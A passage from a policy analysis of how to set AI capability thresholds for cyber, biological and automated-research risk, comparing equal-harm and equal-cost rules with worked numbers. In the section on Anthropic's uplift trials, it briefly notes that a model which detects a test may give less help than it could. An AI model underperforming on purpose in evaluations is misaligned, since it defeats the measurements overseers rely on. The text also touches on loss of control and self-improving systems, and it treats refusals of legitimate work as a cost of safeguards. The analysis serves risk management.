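A model just short of the trigger therefore adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm on a public interface. The trigger is at roughly fifty times the $1 billion reference, and crossing it changes the estimate only slightly. Anterola and colleagues say their trigger is based on the observed jump in ability and would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. That is a reasonable basis for a threshold, but it is a different rule from setting thresholds at equal expected harm.

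The model also cannot show where a $1 billion trigger would lie. Nearly all of the $49.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks, and none of the inputs for those attacks depends on a test score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 1.7 on a smaller budget. Neither completed the attack, so the calculation would assign both the same $49.9 billion, even though they are unlikely to have been equally useful to criminals.

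The trigger looks much better placed if one counts only the more skilled attacks. In the team's model, the harm from the top three tiers is:

```
H = $0.25 billion + $30 billion × completion rate

H = $1 billion when the completion rate is 2.5%
```

At a completion rate of 2.5%, a first success might appear within a few dozen attempts. The cyber trigger is either close to $1 billion or fifty times higher, depending on whether the domain includes phishing and fraud. OpenAI's wording, which mentions hardened targets and bottlenecks to scaling, could support either reading.

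The strictness of the threshold depends on the number of attempts as much as on the capability itself. Anterola and colleagues wanted to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But they chose the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero after just one success. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering safeguards in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The team does insist that testers fix the number of attempts in advance.

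### Other estimates of cyber harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is a better attempt at a full curve. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state operations. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes a year, the chance of success and the damage, and links all four to scores on two hacking benchmarks. A developer could in principle use these models to find the score at which expected harm reaches H*.

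For one scenario, ransomware against small and medium businesses, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Language models simulated the experts for all nine scenarios. The simulated estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but those of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. The human estimates also spread out more on harder tasks, which are the ones that matter for deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

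In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised expected harm above the level without AI, but Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. The risk models are also dated. According to Anterola and colleagues, leading AI systems now score about 93% on Cybench, one of the risk models' two benchmarks, so it is of little use for comparing new systems.

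A narrower estimate concerns computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* identifies the main obstacle as finding the rare flaws that let a worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to exploit such flaws, data-destroying worms would plausibly cause billions of dollars in added damage a year. The equal-harm rule requires estimates of this kind, which attach a rough amount of harm to a specific capability. By comparison, the $0.25 billion that Anterola and colleagues allow for their two most skilled tiers looks low for future models, though they were estimating the effects of a weaker capability.

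### Why biology has no comparable number

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with harm measured in deaths instead of dollars. Anterola and colleagues give the formula but assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm per attack, because there is almost no historical data to estimate them from. They put the number of successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero.

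Cyber estimates can be checked against breach reports, insurance claims and victim surveys, which provide evidence about attempts, success rates and damage. In biology, experts must instead judge how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed at something nobody has been seen to do. Better interviewing can make these judgements more careful and add ranges, but there are no outcomes to compare them with.

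The team also lacked a test that leaves current models room to improve, that several organisations have validated, and that covers the whole path from intention to attack. Models already score near the maximum on written knowledge tests. A test of practical virology knowledge is harder for them, with leading models scoring about 52% compared with 22% for human experts, but it covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials, which compare people working with and without a model, cover more of the path, but no other organisation can repeat them.

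In those trials, people scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so these results may all be noise. A model that detects the test may also give less help than it could.

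Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold would look like but do not set one. AI would cross it if, at the 90th percentile of a simulation based on expert estimates, it at least doubled the chance of completing an attack. The increase would have to come at the stages where physical obstacles and a lack of hands-on skill now stop most people, because models have already reached the ceiling on the informational stages.

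This restriction is hard to square with expected harm. When the chance of success is a product, doubling any factor doubles the result:

```
Before:                          40% × 1% = 0.4%
Informational stage doubles:     80% × 1% = 0.8%
Practical stage doubles:         40% × 2% = 0.8%
```

The two improvements in this invented example are equally dangerous. The practical stage is worth watching more closely because it has much further to rise, but that doesn't justify ignoring a doubling that has already happened.

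The amount of harm a doubling adds also depends on the starting level. A doubling could mean a rise from one expected death a year to two, or from 2,000 to 4,000.

### A biological estimate for one scenario

At least one researcher has filled in the missing values. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have the relevant background, what share could succeed in the laboratory, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would spread, and how many people would die.

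In Righetti's proposal, AI reaches the capability threshold if a randomised trial finds that it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts judges that it also helps produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, AI at this threshold would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase that Righetti values at about $100 billion.

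Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's estimate and supplied their own. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths without the AI capability, the same as Righetti's, and 8,000 with it, so their increase was half of Righetti's. The two estimates are close for a subject with so little data, though the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis. Righetti's 90% range for deaths at the threshold is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

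Righetti's figure of 14,000 is a median, but expected harm is an average, which a few very bad possibilities can pull up. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical when plotted in powers of ten, the average for this range is roughly 58,000. Someone who takes the definition of expected harm literally would therefore set the threshold earlier than they would if they used the median.

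Righetti's threshold corresponds to $100 billion in expected harm, a hundred times the $1 billion reference. If harm is proportional to the number of extra people who succeed, a $1 billion threshold would be an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate instead of 10. Righetti assumes that about 1% of science and engineering graduates could already succeed, so a trial would have to distinguish a 1% success rate from 1.1%. That would take about 160,000 people in each group, by the usual sample-size formula. A strict common limit would therefore put the threshold below what developers could detect, as with the 0.2% rise in cybercrime.

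Righetti's estimate doesn't show that Anterola and colleagues were wrong to give no number for biology. They wanted a threshold that outsiders could verify and several companies could share, and an estimate for lone attackers that relies on one researcher's judgement doesn't meet those requirements. But their cyber estimate also consists mostly of guesses, constrained by a measured total. The evidence for cyber is stronger, but publishing a number only for cyber makes the difference look somewhat larger than it is.

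### A speed limit for AI research

Most of the harm from automated AI research would come through later systems, which may be more useful for misuse and harder to understand or control. Anterola and colleagues judged it infeasible to model how this harm would arise because nothing comparable has happened before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with loss of control, where a lack of historical data hinders estimates and one risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios.

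An estimate for automated AI research could count the harm it brings forward in other domains by speeding up AI progress. Suppose cyber harm of $1 billion a year would normally double in twelve months. If progress were twice as fast, it would reach $4 billion instead of $2 billion, and the extra $2 billion would count as harm from automated research. But defenders would also have better AI sooner, and the calculation would omit loss of control, which is much of the reason for having an AI research threshold.

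The team therefore looked for common ground in what companies had already written. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, sustained for a year. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for "several months". Google DeepMind's requires progress to accelerate substantially, without a number. If r is the normal amount of progress in a year, the extra progress that each of the first two requires is:

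```
Anthropic:  (2r − r) × 1 year        = r
OpenAI:     (5r − r) × m/12 years    = r × m/3

The two are equal when m = 3 months
```

Five times the normal rate for three months gives the same extra progress as twice the normal rate for a year. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold threshold as the shared minimum because they think a model would have to be more capable to cause it, which makes it the less demanding commitment for a company. In practice it is much less demanding, since a company could progress at twice the normal rate for a decade without reaching it.

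To measure progress the team uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. The comparison is with Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days earlier:

```
Recent pace:   (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year
Normal pace:   (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year
Ratio:         43.6 / 16.4             = 2.66
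```

The normal pace is the rate at which scores rose from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview's pace was 2.66 times that, well short of the proposed threshold of 5, which would have required a score of about 175. The ratio is 3.29 if measured instead from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but that interval is only 61 days.

The result looks different when measured by extra progress. Running at 2.66 times the normal pace for 134 days produces about 0.6 of a normal year's progress beyond what would be expected in that time. The team interprets both companies' wording as setting the threshold at one full extra year. By that measure, Anthropic was more than halfway to the threshold in April and would have reached it in about three more months at the same pace.

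The test has some weaknesses. It measures past progress, since a new model's improvement happened before that model could help with any research. It uses release dates, so a company could lower its measured speed by delaying a model. Faster progress might also come from more computing power or staff. Anterola and colleagues argue that this last point matters less than it seems, because rapid progress makes the other risks worse whatever causes it.

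### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

By November, Anthropic had declared its own threshold met, based on its expectations for future models. An outside estimate had appeared a few days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed people about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

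Most of the measurable support for this comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, on which METR finds growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it could not publish much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

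It is less clear whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold in the summer. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR saw the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. That estimate is uncertain by several tenths either way, so it can't settle whether the company had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

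The acceleration that meets Anthropic's threshold is far below the shared minimum of 5, since even the top of METR's range is 3. A regulator who adopted the July proposal would have had no reason to act in November, even though Anthropic had determined that its most important warning about AI research applied.

Neither threshold indicates how much harm to expect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's figures that AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help in under a year, probably with disastrous results. Both can be right, because METR was judging existing models and Mowshowitz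 was judging the later systems they could lead to. The expected harm at this threshold therefore depends on whether one counts harm from later systems.

### How many domains the rule can cover today

Cyber and biology each have an estimate of expected harm at a defined capability, so their strictness can be roughly compared. The July team's cyber trigger corresponds to expected harm of about $50 billion a year on a public interface. Righetti's biological threshold corresponds to about $100 billion, or $50 billion using the reviewers' medians. Taken at face value, the two are about equally strict, and both are far more permissive than a $1 billion limit.

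That agreement is unreliable. Uncertainty about the baseline alone gives the cyber estimate a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Righetti's range of deaths, at the same value per death, converts to about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. The cyber estimate also covers nearly all cybercrime, whereas the biological one covers lone attackers and epidemics but leaves out states and other weapons. A complete biological estimate would be higher, but nobody has worked out by how much.

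To apply the equal-harm rule, a developer has to start from H* and find the capability that produces it. No domain yet has numbers reliable enough to base that decision on. Cyber is the closest, with a measured baseline and a draft of the necessary curve. Biology has only one estimated point on its curve, for one scenario. In AI research, developers can measure speed but have no accepted way to convert it into harm, so any claim that this threshold is as strict as the others is a matter of judgement for now.

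## Setting every threshold at the same marginal cost of risk reduction

The equal-cost rule accounts for the price of safeguards, which the equal-harm rule leaves out. Economists developed the rule in the late 1960s to control smoke and sewage. It transfers well to AI, except that regulators can't measure AI risk the way they can measure smoke.

### Two factories and a tax

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagined a city that wants to halve its sulphur dioxide emissions. If factory A can remove a ton for a tenth of what factory B would pay, the city should ask A to cut much more than B, rather than make every factory cut by 50%.

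To see how large the difference can be, suppose each factory emits 100 tons. Factory A pays $1 to remove its first ton, $2 for its second and so on, while B pays $10, $20 and so on.

```
Equal cuts:   A removes 50 tons, B removes 50     total cost $14,025
              last ton costs A $50 and B $500

Least cost:   A removes 91 tons, B removes 9      total cost $4,636
              last ton costs A $91 and B $90
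```

The air is equally clean either way, but equal cuts cost three times as much. A regulator would need to know both factories' costs in detail to find the cheaper split directly, but a tax avoids this. If the city charges $91 for each ton emitted, each factory cuts emissions until removing another ton would cost more than the tax, so A stops at 91 tons and B at 9. In an appendix, Baumol and Oates prove that a uniform tax reaches any chosen total at the lowest cost. Their proof requires firms to minimise the cost of whatever they produce, but not to maximise profit.

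*Efficiency Without Optimality* (Berta, 2020), a history of these policies, traces the name "equimarginal principle" to a 1970 paper by Larry Ruff and credits Baumol and Oates with the first formal proof. In 1968, John Dales had proposed another way to achieve a chosen standard, which was to let polluters trade permits. The permit price gives every polluter a reason to stop cutting pollution at the same marginal cost.

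Pollution studies give some estimates of how much money this could save. Baumol and Oates cite one case with comparable figures, in which a uniform tax would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. According to Berta, the economist Allen Kneese reported the same ratio for the Delaware estuary. *Equity and Selective Pollution Abatement Procedures* (Carbone and Sweigart, 1976) shows a substantial loss of efficiency when all polluters have to cut at the same rate, using a hypothetical example built on data from Knox County, Tennessee. These calculations concern policies that nobody had tried, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

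Carbone and Sweigart also proposed a compromise in which polluters who act alone would have to make the equal cut. This gives them a financial reason to form coalitions, presumably because members can then leave most of the cutting to whoever does it cheaply. An AI developer is already like such a coalition, because it controls its safeguards in all three domains and can move effort between them without negotiating with anyone.

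Governments have also spent very unevenly on saving lives. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) found that the median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the median measure against injuries $48,000, and the median control on toxic substances $2.8 million. These figures describe whole programmes, so they don't directly show what the last dollar bought in each field. A related analysis, published by the think tank NCPA, comes closer to showing the effect of moving money between measures. It covers 185 measures that cost a total of $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them could have saved 1,230,000 years.

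### Moving one dollar between domains

A developer can reduce total harm without spending more by moving money to the domain where it averts more harm. It can keep doing this until the last dollar spent in each domain averts the same amount.

Real safeguards come in discrete layers, so an invented example with discrete layers is more useful. Each layer costs $20 million a year, and the table below gives the harm it averts, in millions of dollars a year.

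| Layer | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Third | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Fourth | 25 | 5 | 1 |

A developer with $80 million can afford four layers. If it buys two for biology and two for cyber, it averts $360 million of harm. Replacing the second cyber layer with a third biological layer gives up $20 million of averted harm and gains $50 million, so the total rises to $390 million. Replacing the remaining cyber layer with a fourth biological layer would give up $40 million to gain $25 million, so the developer should keep three layers for biology and one for cyber. The last layer it bought costs 40 cents per dollar of harm averted in biology and 50 cents in cyber. With smaller layers, the two costs would converge.

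In general, let x be yearly spending in a domain, R(x) the harm that remains after that spending, and B the budget:

```
Minimise      R₁(x₁) + R₂(x₂) + R₃(x₃)
subject to    x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = B

Solution:     harm averted by the last dollar = 1/λ   in every domain with spending
              harm averted by the first dollar ≤ 1/λ  in every domain without
```

The cutoff λ is the most the developer will spend to avert one unit of expected harm. The solution assumes that each layer in a domain averts less expected harm per unit spent than the one before. If a domain's second layer averted more per unit spent than its first, the developer would have to evaluate the two together.

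Marginal cost should be the same only across the risks that the developer spends money to reduce. In the autonomy column, the first layer of safeguards costs $2 per dollar of harm averted. With a budget of $80 million, the developer should spend nothing on autonomy, and if it won't pay more than $1 to avert a dollar of harm, it should never buy that layer. Oates and Baumol (1975) make the same allowance for pollution in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, where they note that doing nothing can be best when the damage is small and regulation is expensive, because "the cure is worse".

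Spending can also stop while the marginal cost is still below λ. If a company has bought every useful biological safeguard, and the last one cost only 5 cents per dollar of harm averted, more money won't help until somebody invents another.

### Why the common unit has to be harm

The cheapest plan for reducing pollution can depend on whether a regulator counts tons or damage. Atkinson and Lewis (1974) compared two ways to find the cheapest plan for cleaning up the air. One accounts for where each source's emissions drift and finds the cheapest way to meet an air quality standard. The other assumes that a ton has the same effect whatever its source. If the wind carries one factory's smoke out to sea and another's into the city, only the first method will focus the cleanup on the second factory.

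In AI, the equivalent of counting tons would be counting blocked requests or detected intrusions. Suppose a filter blocks a thousand dangerous requests for the same price in biology and in cyber. If a dangerous biological request has a hundred times the expected harm of a cyber one, much more of the money should go to biology, even though the cost per request is the same.

Applying the rule to AI thresholds removes part of its original appeal, which was that it didn't require an estimate of damage. Economists had long recommended taxing each extra unit of pollution by the damage it does. Baumol and Oates doubted that anyone could measure that damage, especially since the correct tax depends on the damage at the optimal level of pollution, which nobody has observed. They proposed that a government instead choose a target in tons and set the tax to reach it. Biological and cyber risk have no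 common unit like the ton, so a developer has to estimate harm to compare them, and today's estimates are poor.

The rule does depend less on the accuracy of those estimates than the equal-harm rule does, if the budget is fixed. If every harm figure in the table of layers were ten times too high, the best use of $80 million would be the same. Only errors that affect one domain more than another would misdirect the money. Under the equal-harm rule, an error common to all domains moves every threshold.

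### Cost-effective without being optimal

A common λ guarantees that a developer gets the most risk reduction for its money, but not that it spends the right amount. In the example, the budget didn't cover the fourth biological layer, which costs $20 million and averts $25 million of harm. A developer who followed the rule perfectly would therefore leave out a layer that would gain society $5 million a year.

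If harm is measured in dollars and a dollar of harm counts the same as a dollar of cost, λ = 1 minimizes the sum of the two. The developer then buys every layer that costs less than the harm it averts. At λ = 0.5 it rejects some layers that are worth their cost, and at λ = 2 it buys some that aren't, but in both cases it reaches its total level of harm at the lowest possible cost. Berta's title, *Efficiency Without Optimality*, describes this compromise.

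Baumol and Oates acknowledged that their standards were "somewhat arbitrary" and wanted governments to use them only where the damage is clearly high and reducing it is affordable. But they thought it "perverse perfectionism" to reject a workable policy because it misses the optimum. The government could tighten a target that proved cheaper to reach than expected, or raise the tax if the river stayed dirty.

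AI developers can't correct themselves so easily. An inspector can measure the oxygen in a river every week, but nobody can observe whether the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. A developer could learn from experience that its safeguards cost less than it expected and tighten its thresholds, but it would get much less feedback on whether the risk had fallen as intended.

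### How strong and when

The discussion so far has been about how much protection to adopt, whereas a capability threshold determines when to start. Dutch engineers and economists encountered the same distinction with dikes.

After the flood of 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high Dutch dikes should be, but he had no formal answer for when to raise them next. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, derived both the height and the timing. A dike ring is a closed line of dikes, dunes and high ground around an area. The expected yearly loss from flooding rises as the water rises and as people behind the dike get richer. The best time to raise the dike is when doing so would reduce the expected loss over one year by as much as the investment costs per year. The timing depends on every cost, including fixed ones such as planning and moving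 equipment to the site. The height depends only on marginal costs, because the decision to build has already been made.

The same reasoning gives a formula for AI thresholds. Suppose a package of safeguards costs K a year and removes a fraction e of expected harm, and harm is rising as models improve. Starting the package one day earlier has a cost and a benefit:

```
Extra cost:           K / 365
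Extra harm averted:   e × H(T) / 365

Cost per unit of harm averted  = K / (e × H(T))
Set this equal to λ:     H(T)  = K / (λ × e)
```

Here H(T) is the trigger harm. Although the ratio K/(eH(T)) covers the whole package, as an average cost would, it is a marginal cost with respect to timing, because it is the cost per unit of harm averted on the first day of protection. Every later day averts more harm for the same money.

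At λ = 1 this matches Eijgenraam's condition for dikes:

```
Dikes:   loss before − loss after = discount rate × investment
AI:      H − (1 − e)H             = K
```

The investment appears as a yearly cost because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. At the 4% rate that the Dutch government prescribed, a 500-million-euro dike costs 20 million euros a year. This figure includes only interest because dikes last and their upkeep is already in the price. But if a company has to replace a $500 million monitoring system every two years, K is at least $250 million a year.

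A tax on expected harm would produce the same trigger. If a developer paid λ dollars for each dollar of expected harm, it would pay λH without safeguards and λ(1 − e)H + K with them. Safeguards would be cheaper when λeH exceeds K. If the developer paid all of K itself, it would start them at the right time without being told when. In practice, users bear much of the cost when a model refuses legitimate work, so the developer would start safeguards somewhat too early.

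Eijgenraam's result also shows that a project can be worth far more than it costs and still be premature, which is often overlooked. Suppose a package of safeguards costs $50 million a year and removes 80% of a biological risk whose expected harm is now $10 million a year and doubles every six months. Over five years, the package would avert about $5.9 billion of harm for $250 million. But waiting one year would save $50 million and allow only about $17 million of additional harm. When harm grows this fast, almost any safeguard passes a five-year cost-benefit test, so passing one is little help in deciding whether to start now.

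The trigger formula doesn't include the growth rate. If a developer can switch safeguards on when it needs them, it can judge each day separately, and rapid growth is no reason to begin before H reaches K/(λe). Growth matters when safeguards take time to build. If harm doubles every six months and safeguards take six months to build, work has to begin when harm is at half the trigger. The Dutch had the same problem with longer lead times, since major flood works took 20 years or more. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2007) therefore recommended a legal test strict enough that dikes would fail it well before their condition became unacceptable, and a separate standard for how high to build them.

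Van Dantzig's original answer kept the chance of flooding the same after each round of building. Eijgenraam showed that this is wrong when the area behind the dike grows richer, because the same chance of flooding then means a larger expected loss. A fixed capability threshold has a similar flaw. If the number of people using such models grows tenfold, a model at the threshold may carry far more expected harm than it did when the company wrote the policy. To keep H(T) at K/(λe), the company would have to lower the threshold over time.

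### When the two rules agree

The equal-harm rule sets H(T) to the same H* in every domain. The equal-cost rule sets H(T) to K/(λe). Since λ is the same everywhere, the two can agree only if K/e is the same everywhere:

```
K₁/e₁ = K₂/e₂ = K₃/e₃
```

The ratio K/e is the yearly price of a package divided by the share of harm it removes. Two packages with the same ratio should start at the same expected harm, even if one costs $100 million a year and removes 20% of harm while the other costs $400 million a year and removes 80%.

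Changing λ doesn't bring the rules closer to agreement, because it multiplies every trigger by the same factor. If one trigger is nineteen times as high as another at λ = 1, it is still nineteen times as high at λ = 0.5.

There is no obvious reason why K/e should be equal across domains. The cost of cyber safeguards depends largely on how much legitimate security work they block, and the cost of biological safeguards on how many researchers need the restricted knowledge. The effectiveness of both kinds of safeguards depends on other factors, such as whether attackers can switch to a different model.

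The Dutch calculations suggest that the best level of protection can vary widely between areas. Eijgenraam found that the best level of expected loss is close to the yearly cost of a standard improvement, so areas that are expensive to protect should tolerate more risk. If two areas would lose the same amount in a flood but one needs a dike twice as long, that area's best flood probability is twice as high. The best probabilities would be equal only if costs were proportional to the potential damage, and Eijgenraam found almost no correlation between the two. For the areas along the Rhine, the legal standards were in the middle of the calculated values, but those values varied enormously, so a uniform standard can be about right on average and still be badly wrong for most of the places it covers.

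Koessler and colleagues' claim that equal risk levels lead to a consistent allocation of safety resources is therefore correct only if K/e is the same in every domain, because only then does setting one H* equalise marginal costs. Otherwise, a company that sets equal risk levels tolerates the same risk in each domain before acting but pays different amounts for the same marginal reduction in risk. Koessler and colleagues partly allow for this when they accept that higher mitigation costs can justify a looser limit. The same condition applies to Anterola and colleagues' harm model. A common harm level derived from it would be cost-effective only by luck, though it might still be easier for outsiders to check.

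### An invented example with three domains

In this invented example, safeguards cost society $50 million a year in biology and remove 80% of the expected harm there. In cyber they cost $600 million a year and remove 50%, and in autonomy they cost $200 million a year and remove 40%.

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (K) | $50 million | $600 million | $200 million |
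| Share of harm removed (e) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| K/e | $62.5 million | $1.2 billion | $500 million |
| Cost per dollar averted at a $1 billion trigger | $0.0625 | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| Trigger at λ = 0.5 | $125 million | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |

With every trigger at $1 billion, the developer pays 6 cents to avert the first dollar of biological harm and $1.20 to avert the first dollar of cyber harm. It starts cyber safeguards when they still cost more than the harm they prevent, and passes up biological safeguards that would prevent much more harm per dollar.

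At λ = 0.5, the biological trigger falls to $125 million and the cyber trigger rises to $2.4 billion, while autonomy stays where it was. If harm doubles every six months in each domain, biological safeguards now start 18 months earlier and cyber safeguards about 7.6 months later. The effect of the switch is:

```
Growth rate g = ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.386 per year
Total harm between two triggers = (higher trigger − lower trigger) / g

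Biology
  More harm averted:   0.8 × (1,000 − 125) / 1.386     = $505 million
  More spending:       1.5 years × 50                  = $75 million

Cyber
  Less harm averted:   0.5 × (2,400 − 1,000) / 1.386   = $505 million
  Less spending:       0.63 years × 600                = $379 million

Net saving:            379 − 75                        = $304 million
```

The total harm averted is unchanged, but averting it costs $304 million less. With all triggers at $1 billion, the three packages together cost $850 million a year and avert $1.7 billion in harm, an average of 50 cents per dollar of harm averted. When harm grows at the same rate in every domain, setting the cutoff λ to that average keeps the total harm averted the same, which makes the comparison between the rules fair.

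The saving happens only once, because after harm has passed both triggers in every domain, the same safeguards are running under either rule, at the same cost. Slower growth in harm increases the saving, because the domains spend longer between the two triggers. If harm doubled every year instead of every six months, each dollar figure in the calculation would double, and the saving would be about $608 million.

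The switch also changes who is harmed, sparing some people $505 million of expected biological harm and exposing others to an additional $505 million of expected cyber harm. Whether that is fair is a separate question, though equal marginal cost can also be defended as fair. Eijgenraam notes that giving everyone behind a dike the same sum to spend on it would lead to roughly the efficient pattern.

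### How accurate the inputs have to be

A slightly wrong trigger costs very little. Suppose the developer overestimates K/e for biology by a factor of two, and so starts safeguards at $250 million instead of $125 million. Starting six months late saves $25 million but allows about $72 million of harm that safeguards would have averted. At 50 cents per dollar, that harm counts for $36 million, so the mistake costs about $11 million.

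Starting at $1 billion, as the equal-harm rule did, misses the right trigger by a factor of eight. By the same method, that error costs about $178 million, sixteen times as much. Each day of protection near the right trigger costs nearly as much as the harm it averts, so starting a few months early or late hardly matters there, but each day of delay is expensive far from that trigger.

The equal-cost rule therefore works with rough estimates, but less well where safeguards are expensive. In the example, K/e is eight times as high for autonomy as for biology, and 19 times as high for cyber. A developer whose estimates were within a factor of two would still start biological safeguards first, but might put autonomy and cyber in the wrong order, because their ratios differ by a factor of only 2.4. Overestimating K/e for cyber by a factor of two would cost about $133 million, and by a factor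 of three about $390 million, which is more than the $304 million saving. If K/e differed between domains by only a factor of two, estimates that rough couldn't show which safeguards should start first, and one common trigger set between the two would do almost as well as separate ones.

### One package or several layers

Each threshold in the example switches on a whole package, which can hide a bad purchase inside a good one. Suppose the biological package consists of a filter that costs $20 million a year and removes 70% of the harm, and a vetting scheme that costs $30 million and removes another 10 percentage points. At λ = 0.5:

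```
Whole package:    50 / (0.5 × 0.8) = $125 million
Filter alone:     20 / (0.5 × 0.7) = $57 million
Vetting scheme:   30 / (0.5 × 0.1) = $600 million
```

A single threshold at $125 million starts the filter too late and the vetting scheme much too early. At that threshold, the whole package costs 50 cents per dollar of harm averted, as the rule requires, but the vetting scheme alone costs $2.40. Two thresholds would be better, one at $57 million for the filter and one at $600 million for the vetting scheme.

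Splitting packages like this combines the two decisions, since each layer's trigger also determines how strong the protection is at any given level of harm. But a framework with thirty thresholds would be hard to test against and harder for outsiders to follow, and the previous calculation showed that small errors in timing add little cost. A company should therefore separate only the layers whose ratios of cost to effectiveness differ greatly.

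### Safeguards that barely work

The trigger formula has the uncomfortable consequence that less effective safeguards raise the trigger. If the autonomy package removed only 4% of harm instead of 40%, its trigger would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. The trigger rises without limit as e approaches zero, so a developer could conclude that the domain it understands least needs no threshold.

That conclusion is right about the package and wrong about the domain. Spending $200 million a year to remove 4% of a $1 billion risk means paying $5 for each dollar averted, and the money would do more good almost anywhere else. But a developer can also respond in other ways, and the formula applies to each of them. Suppose that withholding the model altogether would cost society $3 billion a year in lost use and remove all of the harm:

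```
Weak safeguards:       0.2 / (0.5 × 0.04) = $10 billion
Withhold the model:    3 / (0.5 × 1)      = $6 billion
```

Withholding becomes worthwhile first, at $6 billion. A developer should therefore calculate a trigger for every response it has, including the drastic ones, and act on whichever it reaches first. If it considers only the safeguards it already has, it will wait longest in the domain where they are weakest. The calculation assumes that the domains are independent and that a trillion-dollar loss is a thousand times worse than a billion-dollar one. Both assumptions are doubtful for autonomy.

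### The same example with equal residual harm

A developer could equalise residual harm instead of trigger harm. If each domain in the example is to have $400 million of expected harm left when its safeguards start, the trigger in millions of dollars is 400/(1 − e):

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for $400 million of residual harm | $2 billion | $800 million | $667 million |
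| Cost per dollar averted at that trigger | $0.03 | $1.50 | $0.75 |
| Trigger at λ = 0.5 | $125 million | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |

Biological safeguards now start last instead of first, even though they are the cheapest and most effective. They start only when harm is sixteen times as high as the equal-cost rule would allow. Just before then, the public bears nearly $2 billion a year of biological risk, and $50 million would remove four-fifths of it. Meanwhile, the developer is already paying $600 million a year for cyber safeguards that initially avert only $400 million of harm.

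A higher effectiveness, e, lowers the equal-cost trigger, K/(λe), but raises the trigger for equal residual harm, 400/(1 − e). If engineers improved the biological package from 80% to 90% effectiveness at no extra cost, the equal-cost trigger would fall from $125 million to $111 million. The trigger for equal residual harm would rise from $2 billion to $4 billion, leaving people unprotected for another six months.

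## Measuring what safeguards cost and how much risk they remove

The equal-cost trigger, K/(λe), depends on what safeguards cost society each year and what share of the harm they remove. Developers have published useful measurements for some safeguards, mainly filters, but a filter's computing overhead and refusal rate aren't enough to calculate its cost in dollars. The share of harm that safeguards remove is even harder to measure.

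### Which costs count

The social cost of a safeguard is everything anyone gives up because of it. This includes computing power for filters and monitoring, legitimate work that a model refuses, time spent on identity checks, and security staff and equipment. It also includes benefits that arrive late because a developer delays a model or slows its research.

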